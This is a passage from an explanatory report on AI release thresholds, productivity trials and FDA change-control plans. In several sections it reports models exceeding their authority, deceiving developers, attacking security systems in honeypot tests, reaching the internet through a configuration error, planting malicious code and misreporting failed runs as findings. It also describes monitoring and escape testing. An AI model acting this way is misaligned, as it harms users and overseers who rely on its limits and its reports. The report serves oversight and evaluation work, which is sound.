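| Safeguards during development, whatever the release plans | It added isolation, network barriers and monitoring |
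| Publish test results and the reasons for major deployments | It published a system card dated 3 September |

OpenAI can argue that it obeyed the instruction to halt, because the framework requires a halt only until stricter controls exist, and OpenAI specified them as soon as it suspected a problem. However, it was writing these requirements when it already had the model that needed them, which an earlier update would have avoided. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

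OpenAI disclosed most of this promptly, and in its 18 August statement it acknowledged that it needs an approach that goes beyond the framework. It did not mention in any of its three statements that it had expected to update the framework first. This is therefore a partly disclosed deviation, similar to Anthropic's failure to define its ASL-4 safeguards in time.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered the old framework obsolete for models that can hack on their own. OpenAI's own statement is milder and promises to "evolve" it. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for documenting the safety of a training run before continuing it, and said that a framework to codify these practices was in progress. OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor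 to the 2025 text by early December. It changed its practice considerably, but the written rules have yet to catch up.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Also on 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed it. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help.

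GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two aspects of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more likely to exceed the limits of its task and more prone to deception. For an agent, avoiding deception largely means reporting truthfully what it has done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model went beyond its instructions without asking for further directions.

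Either fault would worry the refund shop. An agent that exceeds its authority might approve a €500 refund, and one that misreports its actions might record that refund as €50. Together, the faults would also make the trial's results unreliable, because the shop counts wrongful payments partly from the agent's own records.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story, also quotes her as saying, "We have an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment". She said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

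### Was there a passing score?

OpenAI does not seem to have published a passing score for these tests before running them, and it is unclear whether it had written one down internally.

The 2025 framework sets no numerical threshold for alignment. A developer can claim that a model is aligned if the model has shown "sufficiently minimal indications" of behaviour such as deception. This claim is optional, since OpenAI can instead show that monitoring would catch the model or that the model lacks the access it would need to do severe harm. As written, the framework probably did not require OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra for failing an alignment test, so the bar that Jain mentioned must have come at least partly from somewhere else.

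*Path to Astra* mentions that OpenAI had strengthened its alignment "thresholds" after the Hugging Face incident, so some internal thresholds presumably existed by the end of August. The announcement does not specify what they were or whether they applied to releases as well as to training.

The predecessor's results provide a public baseline, but not a rule for judging a new model against it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists more than ten alignment tests in its contents, including three on obeying restrictions and two on deceiving users. Suppose a new model is exactly as well aligned as the old one and has an even chance of scoring lower on each of ten independent tests. It will score lower on at least two of them about 99% of the time, so a rule against doing worse on any two tests would block almost every such model, however safe. OpenAI must have considered how much worse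 GPT-6.1 Astra did, or which tests mattered most. Neither Jackson nor the Associated Press story gives the scores.

The public record is consistent with at least two accounts. OpenAI may have set a limit in August, tested the model in September and applied the limit, or its researchers may have found the results alarming and decided that the model was not fit for release. Jain's statement would be true in either case.

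If OpenAI has a fixed limit, it will also hold back the next model with the same scores, but if it relied on judgement, it might release that model in a month when a competitor is ahead. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* links to a report that by 18 November the company had rated a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical in cybersecurity and High in AI self-improvement. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether that version met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed or a different one.

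OpenAI could have resolved this by timestamping a hash of its limits before the tests, which would have kept them private, and then publishing the limits with the result.

Post-hoc rationalisation seems less likely here than in most of the earlier cases, because cancelling the release went against OpenAI's commercial interest. OpenAI made the decision a day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson notes that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. He expects people to dismiss the cancellation as a publicity stunt, but there were signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

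There is also less public evidence about a cancelled model than a released one, because the framework promises public information about major deployments, and a cancelled release is not a deployment. A newspaper was the first to report the cancellation. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has since said that it held back "models, including GPT-6.1 Astra", so there may be other models whose test results nobody outside the company has seen.

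### Rules and judgement

The best argument for judgement is that a list of tests written in advance covers only the faults someone thought of. For example, OpenAI built a honeypot test after the Hugging Face incident. The test gives a model very hard or impossible hacking tasks, along with the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. With its production safeguards removed, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. A plan registered in June would probably have left this test out, and GPT-5.6 Sol could have passed every test on the list.

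The ExploitBench result supports the same argument. A registered plan that relied on that benchmark would have required OpenAI to use a score it had come to distrust. Choosing a new test afterwards was the better decision.

But people who rely on judgement also miss problems. On the day that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute published a report on GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. According to Jackson, the report found that in simulations the model made unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models, created fake identities to deceive developers, and planted malicious code in public software projects. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. Four weeks before the report, OpenAI had called it "our most aligned model to date", which may have been true on OpenAI's own tests.

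A company can combine registered limits with judgement if judgement can only make the decision stricter. It would publish a minimum standard, and its staff could still block a model that met it. To release a model that did not, they would have to disclose a deviation and give reasons. The refund shop could do the same. If its staff discover in the second week that the agent invents customer messages, they should be free to stop it after one wrongful payment, but not to keep it running after seven.

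This arrangement is harder for OpenAI than for the shop, because OpenAI has to choose minimums for tests that are only weeks old, and it might set some of them badly. Even so, readers would learn more from a disclosed exception to a bad minimum than from an unexplained minimum.

### Who should make the decision

Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision, but that no private company should be making it. A company has strong financial reasons to keep its best model on the market, and a cautious company cannot stop a careless rival from releasing something worse. He also thinks OpenAI in particular has given reasons for distrust, because it has repeatedly failed to contain its models and apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough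 to release.

An outside body could still use its own judgement. The UK institute found its worrying results by devising its own simulations, so outsiders can also look for faults that nobody listed. OpenAI knows its models best and can test them much earlier, so it makes sense for the company to keep its power to stop a release, and for someone else to have that power too.

OpenAI's present requirements leave the decision inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outside users. As EconoTimes summarises it, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage:

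- *Research:* OpenAI trains models without live internet access and has teams of its models try to escape. If a model reaches the internet, the system pauses the work automatically. Staff can stop a model's output within 35 seconds, and output from the most capable research models also stops if the control system itself fails.
- *Use by employees:* OpenAI first tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions.
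- *Public release:* OpenAI runs further safety tests, examines the alerts from internal use and has outside parties test its most capable models.

OpenAI had reason to be careful because monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It says demanding stronger evidence slows its releases but gives it more confidence in them.

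EconoTimes reports an exact time limit for switching a model off but no passing score for the safety reviews. A time limit is easier to set than an acceptable rate of deception. It also causes fewer commercial problems, since a shutdown that takes 35 seconds doesn't delay a product launch.

OpenAI now favours some common rules. In September it promised to advocate compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". In *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. If such standards include passing scores for deception and unauthorised actions, an outside reviewer could check the results of a model like GPT-6.1 Astra against them, whether or not OpenAI releases it.

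## Forecast and measured benefits of AI in software and research work

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds concern danger, but whoever deploys an agent also has to show that it helps. Users can misjudge whether it does. In the best-known trial of AI in software work, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

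*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the AI tools available between February and June 2025. METR, the nonprofit that later reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and reuse) and had worked on them for five years on average. One developer, Domenic Denicola, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

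Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. These were leading models at the time but are far behind today's. The developers reported their own hours, including time spent on changes reviewers requested, and usually recorded their screens.

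They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' belief after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% more) |

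The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take long, but they misjudged AI's effect, and many hours of using it barely changed their minds. One likely reason is that each developer did each task only once, so nobody could compare how long the same task took with and without AI.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey. METR reviewed the report and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

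The 19% estimate is imprecise, since its confidence interval almost reaches zero, and it depends on the analysis. A plain comparison of average times gives a 34% slowdown, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this and reported the smaller number as their main result. They could do so only because they had collected the forecasts before randomly assigning the tasks.

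Becker and colleagues also examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Three of these were that the developers knew their projects very well, that the projects were large and complex, and that the AI was unreliable, with developers accepting fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well have saved time even in 2025. The trial is weak evidence of how much today's agents help. Its more lasting lesson is that deployers shouldn't treat staff reports of saved time as a measurement.

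### Time, output, cost and repairs

In the same trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work when they could use AI. A company that counted lines could have announced a large gain even though the tasks took longer to finish.

Earlier field studies counted lines of code, saved changes or proposed changes, and found increases of 14% to 51%. Becker and colleagues object that AI can raise all of these without making anyone more productive, because it may write longer code for the same job or developers may split one change into several. Their objection doesn't prove that the earlier gains were false, since those studies covered other people and other work. But if a company doesn't choose its measure beforehand, it can pick whichever one went up.

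A hypothetical software team shows how much the choice can matter. Without AI, a typical feature takes 8 hours to write, 1 hour to review and 1 hour to repair later. With AI, it takes 5 hours to write, 2 to review and 4 to repair. An hour of work costs €60, and the AI costs €30 per feature.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing time | 8 hours | 5 hours | −38% |
| Writing and review | 9 hours | 7 hours | −22% |
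| Writing, review and later repairs | 10 hours | 11 hours | +10% |
| Total cost | €600 | €690 | +15% |

All four rows describe the same work. The manager who bought the AI would probably quote the first row and might have no other figures for months because repairs come last.

Data from companies suggest that this pattern is common. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data that Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change had all grown several times faster than the gains. The data include no comparison group, so other changes may have caused some of the bugs. Large percentage increases can also start from small numbers, and a team may gladly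 accept twice as many minor bugs in return for faster work. Still, a plan covering only speed would have missed much of what happened.

Measures of staff time leave out the cost of the AI, which can be high for agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. Such measures can also miss benefits, as some developers in METR's trial found working with AI less tiring.

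The refund shop registered staff minutes per request, including time spent correcting the agent, which is a better measure than writing time alone. But its trial lasts a month, and some customers will complain after it ends. The shop could register a second count for three months after launch and state now whether a bad result would reverse the decision to keep the agent.

### When people refuse to work without AI

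METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. It again used coin flips to decide whether the developers could use AI. In February 2026, METR (2026) announced that the results were unreliable and that it was redesigning the experiment.

The raw estimates suggest a benefit. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR had a bigger concern than this uncertainty.

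More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the other five, so it saves 5 hours out of 20, or 25%. If the developer keeps three of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, AI saves 2 hours out of the remaining 14, or 14%. If the developer keeps out all five, the trial shows no benefit. Both trials understate the savings across all ten tasks, even though fair coin flips decide which of the included tasks use AI.

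Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

METR concluded that the true benefit was probably larger than its estimates, but that the data were very weak evidence of how much larger. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warned about posts that overstated the result by presenting the 18% as an established productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* understated the change, stating that the original developers' estimate stayed essentially unchanged when it had moved from 19% slower to 18% faster. That mistake is a reason to check the review's account of the Faros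 data against the original.

A plan can therefore name the right measure and the right comparison and still fail, because the people in the comparison group won't cooperate. The more useful a tool becomes, the likelier this is. METR's alternatives all have drawbacks:

- Shorter trials with higher pay would persuade more people to work without AI, but cost more.
- Giving everyone the same set tasks would stop developers from holding any back, but such tasks resemble real work less closely.
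- Assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce the selection of tasks, but it would put off even more people and make effects harder to detect.

Researchers can also compare an organisation with its own past. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Rundown AI, METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of this. But without a comparison group it could not rule out other causes, and the cause would matter to a company close to a twofold threshold.

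The refund shop is in a better position than METR because it splits requests at random between the agent and staff, so no employee can hold back the tedious ones. The comparison can still go wrong if staff quietly start drafting replies with a chatbot, because they would work faster and the agent would appear to save less time. A year later the shop may have too few trained staff left for any comparison, so it should run the trial before it reorganises the work, and could then keep sending, say, 5% of requests to people. The plan should also state when a trial is void. For example, if more than a tenth of the requests sent to staff involve AI, the shop would record the result as inconclusive, not as a pass.

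### What trial guidelines ask researchers to fix

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury et al., 2026) proposes 33 guidelines for trials that randomly give some people access to AI and measure how they perform. Several concern decisions that researchers should make before collecting data.

Researchers should choose an outcome that reflects the ability they care about, and be wary of convenient ones such as speed. They should define which people, tasks and settings the result is meant to cover, and use the same version of the model throughout. They should randomise individuals or whole teams depending on how easily one person's use of AI affects colleagues, and monitor whether people assigned to work without AI use it anyway.

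The guidelines set out levels of openness and recommend that researchers make stronger causal claims only when others can verify more of the work. At the first level, researchers report whether they preregistered. At the second, they deposit the plan where others can read it. At the third, an independent party such as a journal or auditor confirms that the plan was complete and time-stamped before data collection. COMPare and the retracted paper on rigour show why this independent check matters.

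Kelly and colleagues also set a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. METR's 2025 result would not meet this standard, since its confidence interval corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03. A trial designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect needs about 70% more data to meet the stricter standard. This caution seems right for a claim about AI in general, but it may be excessive for a shop deciding whether to keep one agent, because waiting also has drawbacks and the shop can reverse its decision.

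The slowness of trials is a harder problem. Fixing the model version makes it clear what a trial tested, but by the time researchers have recruited people, collected the extra data and published, most users have moved to a newer model. METR published its results in July 2025, and by the following February it believed that developers were probably getting more help from AI than those results showed.

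### OpenAI's automated research intern

Developers that measure their own progress often set themselves a target instead of running a trial. In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September, it declared in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the goal.

The forecast had an exact deadline but a loose standard for success. OpenAI's September post defines a "research intern" as a system that can do clearly specified research work under a person's direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition comes directly after the sentence that declares success, and the post quotes no earlier definition. It includes no minimum success rate, list of tasks or limit on how much a person may help, so an agent that completes only one in ten three-day tasks could meet this definition.

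OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called GPT-6 Astra the research intern he had wanted, according to the newsletter Latent Space. The post itself relies on OpenAI's measurements of how its researchers use agents. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had completed their tasks, and left out cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

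On 18 November OpenAI published a second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished tasks without human help:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
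| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also varied by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These figures don't refute OpenAI's claim, because its definition allows human direction and the table counts only unaided work, but they don't confirm it either, because even the longer band stops at one working day. If OpenAI had promised in 2025 that agents would finish half of all four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, it would have missed that goal, though it would have met a goal of doubling the March rates by October in both bands. Both goals would have been reasonable, and either would have been more informative than the word "intern".

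The Rundown AI points out another possible cause of the improvement. OpenAI's researchers changed which tasks they gave to agents, so they may partly have learned what to delegate. OpenAI could separate the two causes by giving each new model the same fixed set of tasks. It acknowledges that its measurements are preliminary and that activity such as writing code is hard to connect to research progress. Some of the researchers it interviewed still complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop".

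OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a demanding test of this ability, run by outsiders. Agents tried to discover a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. This task is harder than an intern's, and a single technique is a narrow basis for judging research ability, but the experiment had a definite target that an agent could miss. OpenAI has more than a year to publish a similarly definite target for its own goal, including the tasks, the required success rate, the permitted amount of human help and who will judge the results.

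### Epoch's standard for its own employees

A deployer has less reason than a developer to call a model good enough, because it has to use the model's work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models against the standard it applies to its own staff. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met this standard.

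The six included the top two models on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, so a buyer relying on the index alone could have expected too much of them.

In February, Epoch AI suggested that people pick tasks from their actual jobs and regularly check how well AI does them. Epoch was using this standard before it had results for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, describe the first full round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model got one attempt, no human help and about as much context as a new employee would get. Fable 5.2 first appears in the results in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, where Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report its record score on the general index.

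*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) grades models on a scale where 100% means that a model met every requirement Epoch would apply to an employee's work, so Epoch could hand over the task. The best October models averaged 65%, which is a failing score because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A grader who checked only for completeness might have passed the report.

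Epoch's method has two weaknesses as a registered test. First, its employees were judging whether a machine could do their own jobs, which may have made them strict. Graders who didn't know which work came from a model would help. Second, the set of tasks can change. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong and colleagues disclose this, and dropping an easy task makes sense for tracking what AI still can't do. But if tasks leave the test once a model passes them, a result of "no passes" is partly built in. A deployer should keep such tasks in the count, and could publish a hash of the grading criteria with each round to prove that they hadn't changed.

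The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether an agent's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered for the same project. This fixed standard makes it possible to compare agents released at different times. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the test was released, and that Claude Fable 5 later passed on 15.8%. The newer models also had better scaffolding, so the models alone may not account for the rise.

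## Approving changes to medical AI in advance

By the time researchers finish a trial of an AI tool, its developer has often replaced the model. Makers of medical software can't update as freely, because US law generally requires them to get a significant change authorised before they release it. The FDA, which regulates medical devices, now lets them get some changes authorised in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can release any update that follows the plan without applying again.

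Approving changes in advance is a working answer to the objection that AI systems change too fast for fixed plans. It suits changes that the manufacturer can name beforehand and test against the device's original task, but only some changes to an AI agent meet those conditions.

The FDA proposed such plans in 2019 and Congress authorised them in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how to adopt such plans.

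### The three parts of a plan

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what a plan for an AI device should contain. The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025.

In the first part, the manufacturer lists each planned change, how often it expects to make it, and whether people or software will install it. The FDA recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes, all of which must keep the device within its intended use. The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the model. It includes the acceptance criteria, the results an update must achieve. In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

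In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. To pass, the new version must have significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) must stay within a stated margin of the original's. The example uses letters in place of numbers, but the FDA says a real plan should include specific criteria whenever possible.

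Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points. A new version's detection rate for emergencies is 1 point lower than the original's, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.5 points lower to 0.5 points higher. The new version passes because the whole interval lies within the margin. If a smaller test gave the same estimate but the interval extended to 4 points lower, the version would fail.

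If an update fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and may not release the change. But it may rerun the test if it investigates and finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. That is reasonable when, for example, someone loaded the wrong files, but the manufacturer conducts the investigation itself and has an incentive to find such a cause.

The rules on unexpected results are strict. In the FDA's example, the retrained software unexpectedly turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer cannot advertise this without a new application, whereas many of the clinical trial teams that COMPare examined simply added their unplanned outcomes to the article. In another example, a manufacturer makes a planned change to ventilator software but needs a new application because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the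 one in its protocol.

The FDA reviews the plan before any results exist, as a journal does with a registered report, but it does not routinely review the results afterward, as the journal would. The manufacturer checks each update against the plan's criteria and keeps the results in its own records, and the FDA does not intend to re-examine those updates in the manufacturer's next submission. A device that departs from its plan generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, so the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction. However, the FDA has hardly used its powers over missing trial results, so the existence of these severe penalties is weak evidence that it will impose them.

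### Fibresolve and its first update

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyses lung CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease that doctors find hard to distinguish from many similar ones. It labels each scan "suggestive of IPF" or "inconclusive". The FDA authorised it in 2024 and cleared a change plan for it on 7 November 2025.

The plan allows Imvaria to change the model's architecture, train it on new data and give it extra information about the patient. The FDA's public summary (2025) states that an updated version must be at least "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a set margin. It does not give the margin, the number of patients or a minimum score, so readers cannot work out what result would stop an update.

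The margin became public with the results of the first update. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Imvaria, tested a second version that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. They report in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* that the protocol had set the margin at 10 percentage points.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
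|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (patients with IPF whom it flags) | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity (patients without IPF whom it does not flag) | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily. The two versions disagreed on about 10 of the 300 patients, and the published figures imply that version 2 was correct for eight of them. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the improvement as modest and not statistically significant, so it could be luck, but the plan did not require an improvement.

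A 10-point margin is generous for a device that detects 41% of cases, since an update could detect almost a quarter fewer cases and still be within the margin. Small losses could also add up over several updates. To prevent this, the FDA's guidance recommends comparing each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version. Fibresolve's public summary mentions only a comparison with the previous version.

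#### The standard that the plan inherited

According to the summary, Imvaria tests its updates by the same statistical standards as the original device. The FDA had criticised those standards. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* explains that the original study's two main targets were specificity above 80% and sensitivity no worse than that of a panel of five experts. The experts were told to diagnose IPF only when the signs met a strict guideline, so they caught just 13% of cases, with a specificity of 96%.

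The FDA objected that Imvaria had chosen whichever comparison was easier for each measure. Imvaria's device, Fibresolve, had to beat very cautious experts on sensitivity and a fairly low fixed number on specificity. It met both targets. The FDA wrote that it "disagrees with these endpoints", but authorised the device because the evidence as a whole suggested a small probable benefit.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues give a different target for sensitivity, above 30%. Outsiders cannot tell which one the plan contains without reading it.

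#### Old patients and an uncertain date

The 300 patients in the 2026 test were the same ones Imvaria had used to get the original device authorised. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say that none of them were in the training data, and acknowledge that reusing them is not a new external validation. Reuse is convenient because both versions are tested on identical cases. But a company that tries several updates on the same patients and keeps the best one will tend to overstate its performance. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this.

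It is also unclear how much Imvaria knew about the update's likely performance when it wrote the plan. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the plan as part of the original authorisation, but the FDA's summary shows that Imvaria added it in 2025. That year, Imvaria's chief executive co-wrote a paper on a version of the classifier that combined scans with other patient data. The company may therefore have had a good idea of how such an update would perform before the FDA cleared the criteria. The plan would still have kept Imvaria from loosening the criteria afterwards.

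### How many devices have a plan

Predetermined change control plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined 168 devices from 2024 and found that 28 of them (16.7%) had one. The low figure is unsurprising, since the FDA finished its guidance only in December of that year. But a newer study by Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, also found low use. It found that most manufacturers of AI devices do not use the plans and called this a "missed opportunity", according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

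One reason may be that many manufacturers don't update their models often enough to need a plan. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI after release, manufacturers generally lock their models once a regulator has authorised them.

Anyone can check the FDA database to see whether a device has a plan, but it is harder to find out what the plan requires. The guidance recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the tests and the performance an update must achieve, but it lets manufacturers leave out trade secrets. Fibresolve's summary follows this format but gives no numbers. Disclosing a margin of 10 points would hardly help a competitor copy the software, so there is little reason to keep it secret.

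### Performance after release

An acceptance test shows how an update performs on stored cases. Hospitals then use the update on different patients and with different scanners, both of which change over time.

The best-known warning concerns a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from Epic, a large US supplier of hospital record software. The model had not gone through FDA review. Epic had reported that it would score a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that the figure at their own hospital was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Epic revised the model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their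 own patients' data before using it.

Fibresolve also performed worse on new patients, in this case before its release. Its sensitivity fell from 67% on the data Imvaria used during development to 41% on the 300 patients from other sites, and its specificity fell from 90% to 87%. Poorly suited scans explain part of the drop in sensitivity, which was 55% on the thin-slice scans that the device is meant for, but specificity on those scans was only 82%.

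The test scans dated from 2005 to 2018. The FDA was not sure that the results would hold for modern scans, so it required Imvaria to study the device's performance on them after release. The 2026 test of version 2 used the old scans again.

There is little evidence of how well most devices work. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in accuracy, because such a decline is not a reportable event. Few researchers have measured whether the devices help patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* looked for published studies and registered trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025, and found only three devices that had been tested on patient outcomes.

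An agent deployer can do better than this at low cost. The refund shop could send 5% of each week's requests to both the agent and a staff member, compare their decisions, and register in advance how much disagreement would trigger a new trial.

### Which changes to an agent could be planned

Fibresolve gives one of two answers about one disease, and doctors eventually learn which was right. An agent, by contrast, may get new tools and tasks from week to week. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical agents, notes that regulators designed approval for products that stay fixed, but some agents keep changing after deployment.

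The FDA has not settled how to regulate medical devices based on generative AI, the technology behind most agents. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reported in April that the agency had not yet authorised any such device. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the agency's idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be.

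Those two measures also help to decide when an updated agent needs a new registration. An update can go into the original plan if the agent keeps the same task, powers and users, and if the registered test would detect a decline. It needs a new registration if it lets the agent act with less supervision, makes mistakes more costly, or takes the agent beyond what the test covers. What matters is the kind of change, because even a small edit can give an agent a dangerous new power. For the refund agent, this would give the following division:

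| Change | Covered by the original plan? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the same model | Yes | It must pass the registered test against the original version |
| Shorter returns period | Yes | Staff must first correct the expected answers in the test |
| Read access to parcel tracking | Yes, if the plan names it | The agent learns more but cannot do more |
| Memory of past cases | Only in batches | If the memory changes constantly, there is no fixed version to test |
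| Refund limit raised from €200 to €500 | No | Each mistake can cost more |
| Power to change delivery addresses | No | Thieves could redirect parcels, and the test does not count that |
| No staff review of difficult cases | No | The agent acts with less supervision |
| Sales to business customers | No | The trial included none |

#### Testing every update

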